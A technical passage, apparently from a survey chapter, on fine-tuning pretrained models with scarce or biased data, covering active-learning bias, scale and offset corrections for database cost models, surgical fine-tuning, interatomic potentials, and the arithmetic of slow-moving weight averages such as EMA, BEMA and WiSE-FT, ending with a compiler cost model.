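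Removing the bias also does not always produce a better model. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, weighting improved linear regression but made neural networks that classified handwritten digits slightly worse. The group attributes this to two errors that partly cancel. Overfitting makes the loss on the training data look too low, while active learning usually selects hard examples, which makes it look too high. A cost model selects programs predicted to run fast, which are not necessarily hard to predict, so a compiler engineer should not count on the same cancellation. The group generally recommends the weights for evaluating a finished model, because overfitting to the sample is no longer an issue there.

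Even so, a model can often learn from far fewer examples if it selects them itself. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than seventy studies of models that predict atomic forces, many of which needed about a tenth of the usual number of quantum-mechanical calculations. In one simulation of molten lithium, selecting the structures least like the training data prevented all failures with about 50 extra calculations. Adding a structure at fixed intervals took 1,500 and still did not prevent every failure. But Chepkasov and colleagues also warn that accuracy measured on actively selected data can be inflated, and they report at least one case in which random selection produced a better model. It is therefore sensible to let the model select most of the training data and to reserve some random examples for judging it.

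### From no update to all the weights

An engineer with a first round of data can choose among five degrees of change:

1. No update. The starting model stays in service while the data accumulate.
2. A scale or offset correction, which multiplies every prediction by one number or adds one number to it. The weights stay the same.
3. Training the output layer only, which keeps the features.
4. Training selected layers that match what has changed.
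5. Training all the weights.

Even the smallest correction, a single constant offset, is worth making only with enough examples. Suppose the starting model's errors on the new data have mean δ and standard deviation s. With no update, the model keeps a systematic squared error of δ². An offset estimated from k independent examples removes this error but adds an average squared error of s²/k, so it helps only if k is larger than s²/δ². If δ = 0.1 and s = 0.3, the break-even point is nine examples, so a round of ten barely justifies changing one number.

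In ordinary linear regression with p freely fitted numbers, the added squared error rises to about p × s²/k at the measured points. A network that starts from good weights and trains briefly does not fit each weight freely, so the formula overstates its error, but larger updates still generally need more data. If selection shifts the average of the measured errors by b, the correction also adds b² to the squared error, however large k is.

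Very little data is enough to correct a large, uniform shift. Rensmeyer and colleagues had to reconcile two sets of energies that could differ by an arbitrary constant, and they set the offset from the first labelled structure alone.

A correction's usefulness also depends on how the predictions are used. A database that schedules queries needs accurate runtimes, and one speed factor can improve all of them. A compiler only needs to pick the fastest program, and multiplying every predicted time by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. It therefore needs at least separate corrections for different kinds of program.

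### Cost models for databases on new hardware

*When Is One Query per Template Enough?* (Patel, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of small and large updates. Patel took models that predict how long a database query will run and moved them between machines. The queries come from templates, which are fixed pieces of query code with changeable values. Patel timed 1,162 queries from two standard benchmarks, TPC-H and TPC-DS, in six environments that differed in hardware, number of processors or memory settings. The database ran each query with the same plan in every environment, so only the runtimes changed. This is concept shift, and reweighting old examples to match the new inputs would not help because the inputs stayed the same.

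The simplest correction multiplied all predictions by one speed factor. The more detailed template correction fitted one line for queries that run on one processor and another for queries that run on several, then added an offset for each template with at least one measured query. The table compares both corrections with fine-tuning, using the same small neural network throughout. An error of 1.10 means that a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of 1.10.

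| What changes | TPC-H, 10 queries | TPC-H, 100 queries | TPC-DS, 10 queries | TPC-DS, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| One speed factor | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| Template correction | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.17 |
| Output layers only | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| All weights | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.46 | 1.17 |

The template correction did better than full fine-tuning on both benchmarks with ten queries, but by a hundred, fine-tuning had caught up or moved slightly ahead. The speed factor improved little beyond ten queries, because a single number cannot describe templates that slowed down by different amounts. Differences between templates accounted for 69% to 94% of the variation in slowdown.

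On another dataset, the Join Order Benchmark, which uses real data about films, the template correction did slightly better than fine-tuning when Patel applied both to the same network. With 33 measured queries, one per template, the corrected network had an error of 1.97 and the fine-tuned network 2.01. With ten queries, the corrected network did better in 19 of 20 moves between environments. Fine-tuning looked clearly better when the correction was applied to a model built from decision trees. With 33 queries, that model had an error of 2.41, and the fine-tuned network was ahead in all 20 moves. But this comparison changed the model as well as the method, and the tree model was a poor one for this benchmark, because its error was 2.36 even after retraining on all the new machine's training queries.

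The advantage of small corrections is less certain when the corrected and fine-tuned models are of different types. Before evaluating the later data, Patel registered the prediction that the corrected tree model would beat the fine-tuned network at ten queries. The prediction failed on both benchmarks, as the tree model won in only three of six moves on a larger version of TPC-H and in none on the Join Order Benchmark. It is safer to conclude that an engineer should start from the best available model and try a correction on it before changing its weights.

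The choice of queries to measure also mattered. With 25 measured queries on TPC-H, the corrected tree model had an error of 1.10 when the queries were taken from each template in turn and 1.17 when they were chosen at random. Taking the shortest query from each template saved about seven seconds of measurement but also gave an error of 1.17, because short queries slow down differently from long ones and the sample was therefore biased. On the Join Order Benchmark, random selection did slightly better. Queries from one template there differ in runtime by a typical factor of 2.31, so measuring one gives little information about the others.

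For templates without a measured query, no correction averaged more than 2% better than the speed factor in the first two benchmarks. Retraining on all the other templates hardly helped either. These templates correspond to the region that nobody sampled, and the remedy is to measure a query from each one.

Patel also tested a stream of queries that moved to a new machine without warning. The error was 1.91 with no updates, 1.49 with a correction fitted to the whole history, and 1.21 with the same kind of correction fitted to only the last 50 queries. Using the whole history was less accurate because much of it came from the old machine. Keeping all the old labels can therefore do harm when the right answers have changed.

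In all these experiments the queries came from fixed lists, and the model's predictions did not influence which ones the database ran. The study is good evidence about scarce data, but it does not test the selection bias described above, which a compiler would also have if it timed only the candidates its model rates best.

### Choosing which layers to train

If correcting the output is not enough, the next option is to train part of the network. Surgical fine-tuning trains one group of neighbouring layers and freezes the rest. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, found that the best group depends on what has changed. Training the first block of layers worked best for blurred or noisy photographs. Training a middle block worked best when familiar classes contained new kinds of object, such as different vegetables, and training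 the last layer worked best when the relation between features and labels had changed.

On a set of small corrupted photographs, training only the first block beat training all the weights by almost 3 percentage points on average. Training the early layers helped even with one labelled image per class. Choosing the wrong part of the model to train hurt performance on two realistic datasets, one of medical images from different hospitals and the other of satellite images from different regions and years.

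| Layers trained | Accuracy, medical images | Accuracy, satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Embedding (the first layer) | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |

Training the embedding layer worked best on the medical images but barely helped on the satellite images, and training the last three layers did almost the reverse. On each dataset, training a badly chosen part did worse than training the whole network, so partial training is safer only if an engineer has some idea of what changed. Lee and colleagues also tried choosing layers automatically by the size of their gradients, which could beat full fine-tuning but not the best manual choice. They used held-out labelled images from the new conditions to choose learning rates and decide when to stop training, but an engineer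 with only a first round of ten examples has none to spare for this.

The case for freezing layers is strongest when labels are missing and updates accumulate. The group adapted image classifiers to unlabelled corrupted pictures by training them to make more confident and consistent predictions across altered versions of each picture. They either restored the starting weights after every picture or kept each update. On ImageNet-C, a large collection of corrupted photographs, the starting model was 46.5% accurate. Training all the weights raised accuracy to 47.8% with restarts but lowered it to 1.8% when updates accumulated. Training only the first block with accumulated updates raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%. Freezing most of the network prevented the collapse here because image corruption mainly affects the early layers. Training only the last layer left accuracy unchanged.

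### Starting models and training procedure

Work on atomic forces suggests that full fine-tuning may not be the main source of trouble. Chemists take large pretrained models that predict the energies of arrangements of atoms and the forces between them, and fine-tune them for particular materials. Early attempts often failed, so many groups restricted the updates. Tompa, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models*, suspected that the main causes were weak starting models, wrong reference energies and unstable training. They compared seven fine-tuning strategies on five kinds of material, with between 5 and about 950,000 training structures.

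The starting model made a large difference. Two models were fine-tuned with the same procedure, both without data from the midpoint of a chemical reaction. The one pretrained on a newer and broader database reproduced the reaction's energy barrier accurately, while the one pretrained on an older database gave an erratic curve.

These models predict energy relative to that of isolated atoms. A different quantum-mechanical method gives those atoms different energies, so switching methods offsets the reference energies. A common shortcut is to estimate the offsets by averaging the energies in the new data, but this mixes the energy of the atoms with that of the bonds between them. Tompa and colleagues instead chose one offset per element to make the starting model's predictions fit the new energies as closely as possible. For a battery material, force errors were two to three times as large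 with averaged offsets as with fitted ones, a bigger difference than that between fine-tuning methods. For ice, they fine-tuned on 25 structures and then ran simulations at 100 kelvin. The simulations failed under all three fine-tuning methods they tested when the offsets were averaged, but all remained stable with the fitted offsets.

These results fit the theory of feature distortion, because correcting the offset before fine-tuning removes an error that would otherwise spread through the network. The small correction is therefore worth making even if an engineer plans to train all the weights afterwards.

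Tompa and colleagues also recommend switching off weight decay, a common setting that pulls weights toward zero and so away from their pretrained values. They lowered the learning rate and raised the decay of an exponential moving average of the weights, and report that these changes were essential for stable full fine-tuning. With these precautions, ordinary fine-tuning was among the most accurate methods for a narrow task and usually beat training from scratch.

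It did not stop forgetting, however. After full fine-tuning on organic and biological molecules, errors on the original inorganic materials rose by orders of magnitude. The group also searched for "holes", arrangements in which the model wrongly predicts that atoms pushed close together attract each other. Fine-tuning on salt solutions produced many holes, and more training data produced more, even as accuracy on the solutions improved. Ordinary tests would have missed the problem, because simulations at moderate temperatures never reached the holes. The holes would matter in a search for new materials, which deliberately explores unusual arrangements.

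Freezing layers was an unreliable remedy. Training only the final output layers avoided the holes because it didn't change the layers that represent close contacts. But freezing just the lowest layers and training the rest produced some of the worst results, so changing fewer weights is not always safer. Replay worked better. The model trained on both the new data and a broad set of other structures, with a separate output for each of the two sets, and kept nearly its original accuracy with few or no holes. The starting model itself could label the replayed structures, so replay works even if the original training data are unavailable. It took roughly 3 to 15 times as much computation.

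In *An efficient forgetting-aware fine-tuning framework for pretrained universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on about 900 structures of one battery material. They tried three of the usual approaches: training all the weights, training all the weights at a tenth of the learning rate, and training only the output block. All three caused substantial forgetting, with high errors on the original data, and training only the output block also learned the new material poorly. The starting model came from the same older database as the weaker models in the 2026 comparison, which may have made the forgetting worse. But the newer models also forgot, so old knowledge still needs protection even with a better starting model.

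Kim and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved. The lower learning rate kept them about as close to their starting values as did a penalty on changing the weights that matter most for the old data. But the penalty preserved much more of the accuracy on that data, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. A slow copy also reduces how far the weights move, but it doesn't single out the ones that the old knowledge depends on.

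## The arithmetic of a slow-moving copy

A slow copy applies the same averaging to every change in the live weights, whether the change comes from noise, biased data or real learning. How much of a change reaches the copy depends only on the decay β and how long the change lasts, so an engineer can work out most of the copy's behaviour before training. The simplest calculations assume the copy has no influence on training. If the copy supplies self-labels or the next round's starting weights, its errors also feed back into the live model.

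### What the copy contains

Let w₀ be the weights of the starting model and w₁, w₂ and so on the live weights after each step. The copy begins at w₀. After one step it is βw₀ + (1 − β)w₁, and after two it is β²w₀ + (1 − β)βw₁ + (1 − β)w₂. After n steps,

copy = βⁿ × w₀ + (1 − β) × (wₙ + βwₙ₋₁ + β²wₙ₋₂ + … + βⁿ⁻¹w₁)

The coefficients add up to 1, so the copy is a weighted average of the starting model and all later live weights. Among the live weights, the newest count most, and each older set counts β times as much as the one after it. The starting model's share after n steps is βⁿ, which halves about every 69 steps for β = 0.99, every 693 for 0.999 and every 6,931 for 0.9999.

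| Decay β | Starting model's share after 20 steps | After 100 | After 500 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Morales-Brotons and colleagues give 0.9 to 0.9999 as the usual range of decays, which covers half-lives from under 7 steps to almost 7,000.

A copy's half-life in gradient steps depends on both the decay β and how often the update rule runs. At β = 0.99, a copy that updates after every gradient step has a half-life of 69 gradient steps, but one that updates once per round of 50 gradient steps has a half-life of about 3,450. Replacing β with β^T keeps the half-life the same when the rule runs every T steps instead of every step.

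*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the decay to the update interval in a system that learns to drive in a simulator. The system scores possible manoeuvres with slow copies of networks that predict rewards and collisions. For the reward networks, the intended decay is 0.9 per thousand driving steps. The copy updates every 256 steps, so each update uses a decay of 0.9^0.256, or about 0.973. This adjustment keeps the half-life at about 6,600 driving steps, or 11 minutes at the simulator's ten steps a second, whatever the update interval.

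The copy may not need frequent updates. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found no difference in results between updating it after every step and after every 16 steps. They also kept five copies with different decays during one training run, which lets an engineer compare decays without retraining.

### Noise and lag

Suppose the live weights jitter around a fixed point, with an independent error of variance σ² at each step. The variance of the copy settles at σ² times the sum of the squared coefficients:

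(1 − β)² × (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) × σ² = (1 − β)/(1 + β) × σ²

At β = 0.99, this leaves 0.5% of the variance, so the typical error falls to 7% of its former size. At β = 0.999, the typical error falls to about 2%.

These figures are too optimistic for real training, because each gradient step begins where the last one ended and successive errors are therefore similar. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, worked out the case of a single weight with a quadratic loss. Each step multiplies the weight's distance from the optimum by b = 1 − learning rate × curvature, then adds fresh noise. The variance factor becomes

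(1 − β)(1 + βb) / ((1 + β)(1 − βb))

When b = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. When b = 0.99, a copy with β = 0.99 only halves the variance, and one with β = 0.999 leaves 9% of it. Fine-tuning usually takes small steps, so b is close to 1 wherever the loss is fairly flat. A copy therefore needs a longer memory than the independent-noise formula suggests.

Hu and colleagues also show that averaging may not give the best weights even when the gradients are unbiased. If the loss rises more gently on one side of the minimum, noise pushes the live weights farther on that side, so the copy settles at an average that is off the minimum.

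Now suppose the live weights move steadily by d per step, perhaps because they are adapting to a new chip. The copy falls behind until the gap reaches

lag = d × β/(1 − β)

The copy ends up 99 steps of movement behind the live weights at β = 0.99 and 999 steps behind at β = 0.999. From then on it moves as fast as they do. Qu and colleagues calculate that the copies of the reward networks in the driving system cut the typical size of independent noise to 12% of its original value and lag by at most about 37 updates, or 16 minutes of driving.

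The variance factor times the lag in steps is β/(1 + β), which is just under one half for any slow copy. Cutting the variance from independent noise to a tenth therefore makes the lag about ten times as long.

### Short errors and lasting ones

Early biased data cause a temporary offset in the weights, unlike random jitter or steady drift. Suppose the live weights are displaced by 1 for 20 steps, and then better data bring them straight back. After n biased steps the copy's displacement is 1 − βⁿ, and once the live weights return, it is multiplied by β at each step. The table compares this with a biased period of 500 steps.

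| Biased steps | Weights | Largest displacement | Displacement summed over all steps | Squared displacement summed over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Live model | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | Copy, β = 0.99 | 0.18 | 20 | 1.9 |
| 20 | Copy, β = 0.999 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 500 | Live model | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 500 | Copy, β = 0.99 | 0.99 | 500 | 401 |
| 500 | Copy, β = 0.999 | 0.39 | 500 | 107 |

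The copy's displacement, summed over all steps, is the same for every decay, because each set of live weights enters the copy with a coefficient of 1 − β, then β(1 − β), then β²(1 − β), and over time these add up to 1. A slower copy spreads the same total error over a longer period. At β = 0.999, the copy's displacement peaks at 0.02 after 20 biased steps, but takes about 680 more steps to fall below 0.01, even though the live weights have already recovered.

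Whether spreading out an error helps depends on how the harm grows with displacement. Near a minimum, the loss usually grows with the square of the distance, so many small errors do less harm than one large one. In the 20-step example, the total squared displacement falls from 20 to 1.9 or 0.2. A small displacement may also leave a compiler's ranking of programs unchanged, and so do no harm. But if harm is proportional to displacement, the copy delays the harm without reducing the total.

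A copy gives little protection if its half-life is short compared with the biased period. In the 500-step case, a copy at β = 0.99 ends up almost exactly where the bad data took the live model. To keep all but a tenth of a 500-step error out of the copy, 1 − β⁵⁰⁰ must be at most 0.1, which requires a β of about 0.9998. The half-life is then about 3,300 steps, and useful changes reach the copy just as slowly. If the first 20 steps had been a real improvement, a copy at β = 0.999 would have taken in only 2% of it by step 20.

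If the bias never ends, the copy's displacement approaches 1 whatever the decay, and reaches half of that after one half-life. Averaging removes noise and spreads out short errors, but it follows a lasting bias. A slow copy is therefore well suited to a stability gap from which the live model recovers within a few dozen steps. It is a poor remedy for a cost model that never receives timings for an entire family of programs, because the error stays in the live weights and the copy only delays its effect. That delay is useful if somebody checks the live model in the meantime.

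### When averaging weights makes sense

These calculations describe a model's weights, not its predictions. A network's predictions do not depend linearly on its weights, so averaging two good sets of weights can produce a bad network. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged if a = b = 1 or a = b = −1. Averaging these two sets of weights gives a = b = 0, which makes the network return zero for every input.

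The problem nearly disappears when the two sets of weights are close together. Averaging (1, 1) with (1.2, 0.9) gives a network that multiplies its input by 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045. The original networks multiply it by 1 and 1.08, so averaging their outputs would give 1.04 times the input. The difference is a quarter of the product of the gaps between corresponding weights, 0.2 × 0.1 / 4 = 0.005, so halving both gaps would divide the difference by four.

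In the common case where training changes only a linear output layer, averaging the weights gives the same scores as averaging the models' outputs, as Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. An engineer who keeps the features frozen can therefore average the weights safely.

If more of the network changes, the engineer has to test how well mixed weights perform. The usual test combines two sets of weights in various proportions and measures the error of each mixture. If the error never rises noticeably above the average error of the two original networks, they have linear mode connectivity. A noticeable rise above that average is called a barrier.

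Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained pairs of image classifiers from identical random weights, showing each the same images in a different random order. For all but the smallest network, error along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights rose to the level of random guessing. The researchers then trained a single network first and split it into two copies partway through. The rise in error disappeared if the split came after 3% of training for a small network, or 20% for a larger one on ImageNet. Early training had evidently determined which low-error region both copies would end up in.

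Averaging the weights of two models is more promising when they share more training, as a fine-tuned model does with the model it started from. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found high accuracy all along the line between the old and new weights. On six test sets that differed from the fine-tuning data, the midpoint, an equal average of the two sets of weights, was 1.7 to 23.2 percentage points more accurate than the fine-tuned model. On data like the fine-tuning set, it was at most 0.3 points less accurate.

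In language models, the amount of further training seems to matter most. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) found no pronounced barrier between a 1.7-billion-weight model and versions of it from a long fine-tuning run on mathematics. But they found severe barriers between Qwen2.5, a family of general language models, and Qwen2.5-Coder, the versions its developers had trained much further. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar difference. Four models had no barrier after ordinary fine-tuning, but for models that had gone through more pretraining, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats along the line. A rise of 6.7 nats makes the typical probability of the correct next word about 800 times lower. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, had a barrier of about 2.8 nats when the test mixed only its last block of layers, though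 most of its other blocks had none.

Early online updates are tiny compared with further pretraining, so a barrier is unlikely in the first rounds. It is still possible, because Pusch and colleagues found barriers with two of their four algorithms. A slow copy also mixes many sets of weights, so low loss along the line between two of them does not guarantee low loss for the copy. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Yunis and colleagues that found low loss throughout the region spanned by the endpoints of several training runs. This is encouraging, but an engineer should still test the copy itself, along with a few mixtures of the starting and live models.

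A copy can also fail when its averaged weights are good. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that some very slow copies of an image network failed because of the running averages in their batch normalisation layers. Recomputing those averages from the training data restored full performance. In online use, the data used to recompute them also have to be representative.

### Correcting for the starting model

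Some implementations remove the starting model from the average. The unrolled formula gives the correction directly:

corrected copy = (copy − βⁿ × w₀) / (1 − βⁿ)

This leaves a weighted average of the live weights since training began. An average that starts from zero needs the same division by 1 − βⁿ, because the coefficients of its live weights add up to 1 − βⁿ rather than 1.

Another method begins with a low decay and raises it. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* (2025), which describes a model that infers activity in brain areas that nobody recorded, sets the decay at step n to

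min(1 − 1/(n + 1), 0.999)

For roughly the first thousand steps, this produces a plain average of the weights so far, and after that an ordinary exponential average. The paper's reason is that early estimates are unstable and would bias the average.

That makes sense for a network with random starting weights, which are worth forgetting quickly. In online fine-tuning, the starting model already works and the first updates are suspect, so the correction removes most of the protection when it is most needed. Suppose again that β = 0.999 and the first 20 steps are biased. The corrected copy is displaced by the full 1 throughout those steps, because it averages only biased weights. Twenty steps after the live model has recovered, the corrected copy is still displaced by 0.50, compared with 0.02 for the uncorrected copy.

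The pull toward the starting model is a disadvantage if that model is wrong about the new conditions. If its predictions are all off by a similar amount, the engineer can correct the offset first and start both the live model and the copy from the corrected version. This keeps the old features and gives the copy a better model to pull toward. The pull toward that model still fades over time with a slow copy, unlike with a fixed anchor.

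### Removing the lag

Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, try to keep the noise reduction and remove the delay. Their method, called BEMA (for bias-corrected exponential moving average), comes from a simple model of training. Take one weight with a quadratic loss of curvature a and its minimum at μ. Without noise, the weight moves toward μ at a speed of a × (μ − w). Over a time T, its total movement is therefore

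w_T − w₀ = a × T × (μ − average w)

and solving for the minimum gives

μ = average w + (w_T − w₀)/(a × T)

The average alone falls short of the minimum because it includes weights from early in training. The second term makes up the difference by extending the average in the direction the weight has travelled. Block and Zhang prove that when the gradients contain random noise, this estimate is unbiased and has the smallest squared error of any unbiased estimate.

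Nobody knows the curvature of a real language model in every direction, so the practical version uses a single multiplier α that shrinks during training:

BEMA copy = ordinary copy + α × (live weights − starting weights)

Block and Zhang tested BEMA mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, which they fine-tuned in two passes over about 930,000 examples. The ordinary average was slower than plain training at first but eventually reached a lower loss on held-out text. BEMA learned faster than both. It also scored higher on yes-or-no reading questions, school mathematics problems and high-school exam questions, and reached a given accuracy in fewer steps.

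Performance on the reading questions collapsed when the method's correction was too strong. Updating the copy every 100 steps instead of every 400 sped up learning but sometimes led to overfitting. On two other models, Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-1B, plain training sometimes did better than either kind of average, although Block and Zhang note that both models often failed to answer in the required format.

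These experiments used a large, fixed dataset, so they support BEMA where noise is the main problem. They do not test it on a few biased examples, where the derivation gives a reason for caution. BEMA estimates μ, the minimum for the training data. If those data are biased, μ is in the wrong place and BEMA reaches it sooner. In the 20-step example, an ordinary copy at β = 0.999 is displaced by at most 0.02. With α = 0.3, for example, BEMA raises this to 0.32 until the live weights return to their starting point. If they never return, BEMA can overshoot them, because it adds a fraction of their total movement to an average that has almost caught up.

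Lag is therefore a drawback when the data are good, but it helps protect the model when they are doubtful. So far there is little evidence that it helps to use an ordinary copy first and switch on the correction once the data have improved. When Block and Zhang waited 500 or 1,000 steps and measured movement from that point, BEMA did much worse than when it began at once. But those runs also delayed the averaging, so it is still unclear whether averaging from the start and adding only the correction later would work.

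Another method changes the training instead of the lag. In *Training for the Model You Return*, Au and Block (2026) keep an ordinary average of the weights and regularly pull the live weights partway toward it. When they fine-tuned three language models with one to two billion weights each, this gave a lower loss than plain training or averaging without the pull. At full strength, the pull sets the live weights equal to the average, so training continues from the averaged copy.

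## Using the slow copy as the working model, or restarting each round from it

The simplest way to use a slow copy is to have it make the predictions while the live model trains as it would without the copy. A more invasive option is to start each round of training from the copy, which changes what the live model learns. The evidence for using the copy only for predictions is cleaner, although it comes from benchmarks where the labels are correct and the model cannot influence the order in which data arrive.

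### Serving the copy

Soutif-Cormerais, Carta and Van de Weijer (2023), in *Improving Online Continual Learning Performance and Stability with Temporal Ensembles*, trained image classifiers with replay on a stream of small batches. One of their benchmarks, Split-MiniImagenet, introduces its classes in 20 successive tasks. At test time the network has to tell all the classes apart without knowing which task an image came from. The group compared three ways of making the predictions:

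| What makes the predictions | Accuracy | Memory for networks |
|---|---|---|
| The live model | 26.2% | 4 MB |
| An ensemble of networks saved every 10 steps | 32.1% | 1,840 MB |
| The slow copy | 36.3% | 8 MB |

The ensemble averages the outputs of its saved networks, about 460 judging by the memory it uses. The slow copy did better, though it needs only one network besides the live model. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suggest it did better because it averages many more sets of weights and emphasizes the later, better ones.

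Averaging helps here partly because the live model is always biased towards the classes it was trained on last. Networks saved during different tasks are biased towards different classes, so their biases partly cancel. When the group built ensembles of 20 networks and varied only how many tasks those networks came from, the accuracy gains grew with the number of tasks. The best ensembles were over 40% more accurate, in relative terms, than the worst. This benefit is mostly missing in the first rounds of online fine-tuning, since the live model has been trained on only one or two kinds of data. The copy is steady in those rounds because the starting model still makes up a large share of it.

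The copy also reduced the stability gap. To measure this, the researchers used a worst-case accuracy that combines the newest task with the lowest point reached on each earlier one. After k tasks it is

worst-case accuracy = (1/k) × accuracy on the newest task + (1 − 1/k) × average of the lowest accuracies on earlier tasks

Serving the copy improved the stability measures by up to 32.3%, with the largest gain on Split-Cifar10, a set of small photographs. This matches the arithmetic for brief drops in the live model.

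### Rounds of data without any shift

Training on a new round of data can damage a model even if the data are representative. Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, split image collections into chunks with the same mix of classes and trained a network on one chunk after another, without returning to earlier ones. They compared this with ordinary training on all the data at once, and with the usual continual-learning test, in which each chunk contains new classes. All results in the table are for 10 chunks or tasks. The last two columns show training with a replay method that also stores the network's earlier outputs.

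| Image collection | All data at once | Chunks with the same mix of classes | Chunks with new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 73.7% | 63.4% | 53.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 60.6% | 50.5% | 39.0% |

About half of the loss therefore came from splitting up the data, and the rest from the change of classes. Accuracy fell further with smaller chunks, to about 45% on CIFAR-100 when each chunk held 1,000 images.

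With 50 chunks, the network reached 100% accuracy on each chunk while training on it, but its accuracy on those images soon fell to about the same level as its accuracy on the test images. It had fitted the details of each chunk and then lost them while fitting the next. Established continual-learning methods did no better than plain training in this test, except for some replay methods when the chunks were so small that the stored examples added substantially to them.

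Averaging the weights once per chunk did help, and the benefit carried over to the test with new classes. Averaging at the ends of chunks makes sense because two chunks contain different images, so the errors in their final weights are more independent than those of successive gradient steps. If those errors were fully independent, averaging ten sets of weights would cut the variance to a tenth. But weights saved a whole chunk apart also differ more, so a loss barrier is more likely to separate them.

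How far this applies to an online loop depends on whether the loop keeps its data. A classifier that discards each day's images after training is in much the same position as Lee and Storkey's networks, but a compiler that keeps every timing and trains on all of them doesn't rely on its weights alone to retain what it learned, because it still has the old timings to train on.

### When stability is no longer the shortage

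Keeping plenty of old data brings a different problem. When Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) let image classifiers keep many more old examples, forgetting shrank, but the classifiers became worse at learning new classes. In *Forget Forgetting*, they argue that the usual tests of continual learning, which often keep only about 4% of the training data, are unrealistic because storage is now so cheap. They quote less than $25 a month to store a terabyte, against more than $30 an hour to rent a machine with eight A100 processors.

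Cho and colleagues split the gradient into a part from new data and a part from old data, as in the account of the stability gap. The more old data each batch contains, the less weight the new part gets. They connect the resulting small updates to the similarity between the two gradients. Similarity alone can't explain them, because the average of two identical gradients has the same length as each one. The old gradient also has to be small, as it is just after a switch to new data. If new examples make up a tenth of each batch and the old gradient is zero, the first step is a tenth as long as it would be on new data alone.

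A slow copy would add more stability to a model that already has too little plasticity, so the group's method combines averaging with partial resets. The network trains on the new task for a warm-up period, during which the method ranks the weights by running averages of their gradients and squared gradients. It then moves the least active weights back toward their earlier values so that they can learn something new, and keeps a running average of all the weights for stability. Cho and colleagues report that this matched or beat the best existing methods with a third to a quarter of the computation, both for image classifiers and for language models that learned a series of instructions. Because the method used resets and averaging together, these results do not isolate the effect of averaging.

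An engineer who replays a large store of old data already has much of the protection that a slow copy offers, so they can choose a decay that makes the copy update faster than an engineer with no old data could.

### The copy also chooses the data

In all these experiments, the data came in the same order whichever model made the predictions, so predicting with the slow copy could not affect training. In an online loop it often does. For example, if a compiler ranks programs with the slow copy, the live model trains on timings of programs that the copy selected.

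Suppose the live model learns from the first ten timings that a family of programs is slow on the new chip. After 20 gradient steps, the weights of a copy with β = 0.999 are still 98% those of the starting model, so the copy keeps recommending that family, and the compiler keeps timing programs that the live model already predicts will be slow. This protects the loop if the live model's update was bad, but wastes measurements if it was good.

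A sensible compromise is to let each model choose some of the ten. Every timing can go into the training data whichever model picked it, and the engineer gets a small comparison of the two models on the real chip in every round. The problem doesn't arise for a classifier whose images and correct labels arrive regardless of its predictions, because serving the copy doesn't change the data.

### Mixing with the starting model after training

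The share of the starting model in a slow copy depends on the decay and the number of steps, both of which the engineer has to settle in advance or keep track of. WiSE-FT, the method that Wortsman and colleagues used to average CLIP with its fine-tuned versions, leaves the decision until after training:

served weights = (1 − α) × starting weights + α × fine-tuned weights

The same α applies to the whole network. The engineer keeps both sets of weights, so trying a different α requires no further training. The served model runs as fast as before.

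A slow copy that retains half of the starting model is different from an equal mix of the starting and fine-tuned models. Suppose the weights move steadily from 0 to 1 during fine-tuning. The equal mix is then at 0.5, but the slow copy is only at 0.28, because its other half averages weights from all stages of training, including the early ones when they had hardly moved. If the weights then stay at 1 for the same number of steps, the slow copy reaches 0.64 while the equal mix stays at 0.5.

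The two methods therefore suit different kinds of distribution shift. A fixed mix keeps protecting abilities that the new data never exercise, such as recognising drawings when all the new images are photographs. Wortsman and colleagues found their large gains on shifted images in this situation. A slow copy loses that protection as training goes on. But if the right answers have changed, a fixed mix still includes weights that produce the old answers, whereas their influence on a slow copy eventually fades.

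Choosing α also takes data. Testing a dozen values on ten examples from the first round will mostly pick the value that happens to suit those ten. An equal mix is a reasonable default until there are enough representative examples to choose better. The mix also needs its own test for a barrier before deployment.

### Restarting each round from the copy

The clearest example of restarting comes from the compiler cost model that has served as an example from the beginning. Qiao and colleagues call the version of Pruner with a slow copy MoA-Pruner, short for momentum online adaptation. It works as follows:

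1. The slow copy and the live model both begin with the weights of a cost model pretrained on about six million programs timed on a K80, an old NVIDIA graphics processor.
2. A hand-written formula selects 512 promising programs for one piece of the neural network, and the compiler adds some random ones. The live model ranks them all, and the compiler times the best ten.
3. The compiler sets the live model's weights back to those of the slow copy, then trains the live model on every timing so far.
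4. The slow copy moves one per cent of the way toward the newly trained live model, which corresponds to β = 0.99.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat for 200 rounds. The live model does all the ranking. The slow copy is only the starting point for training and never selects a program.

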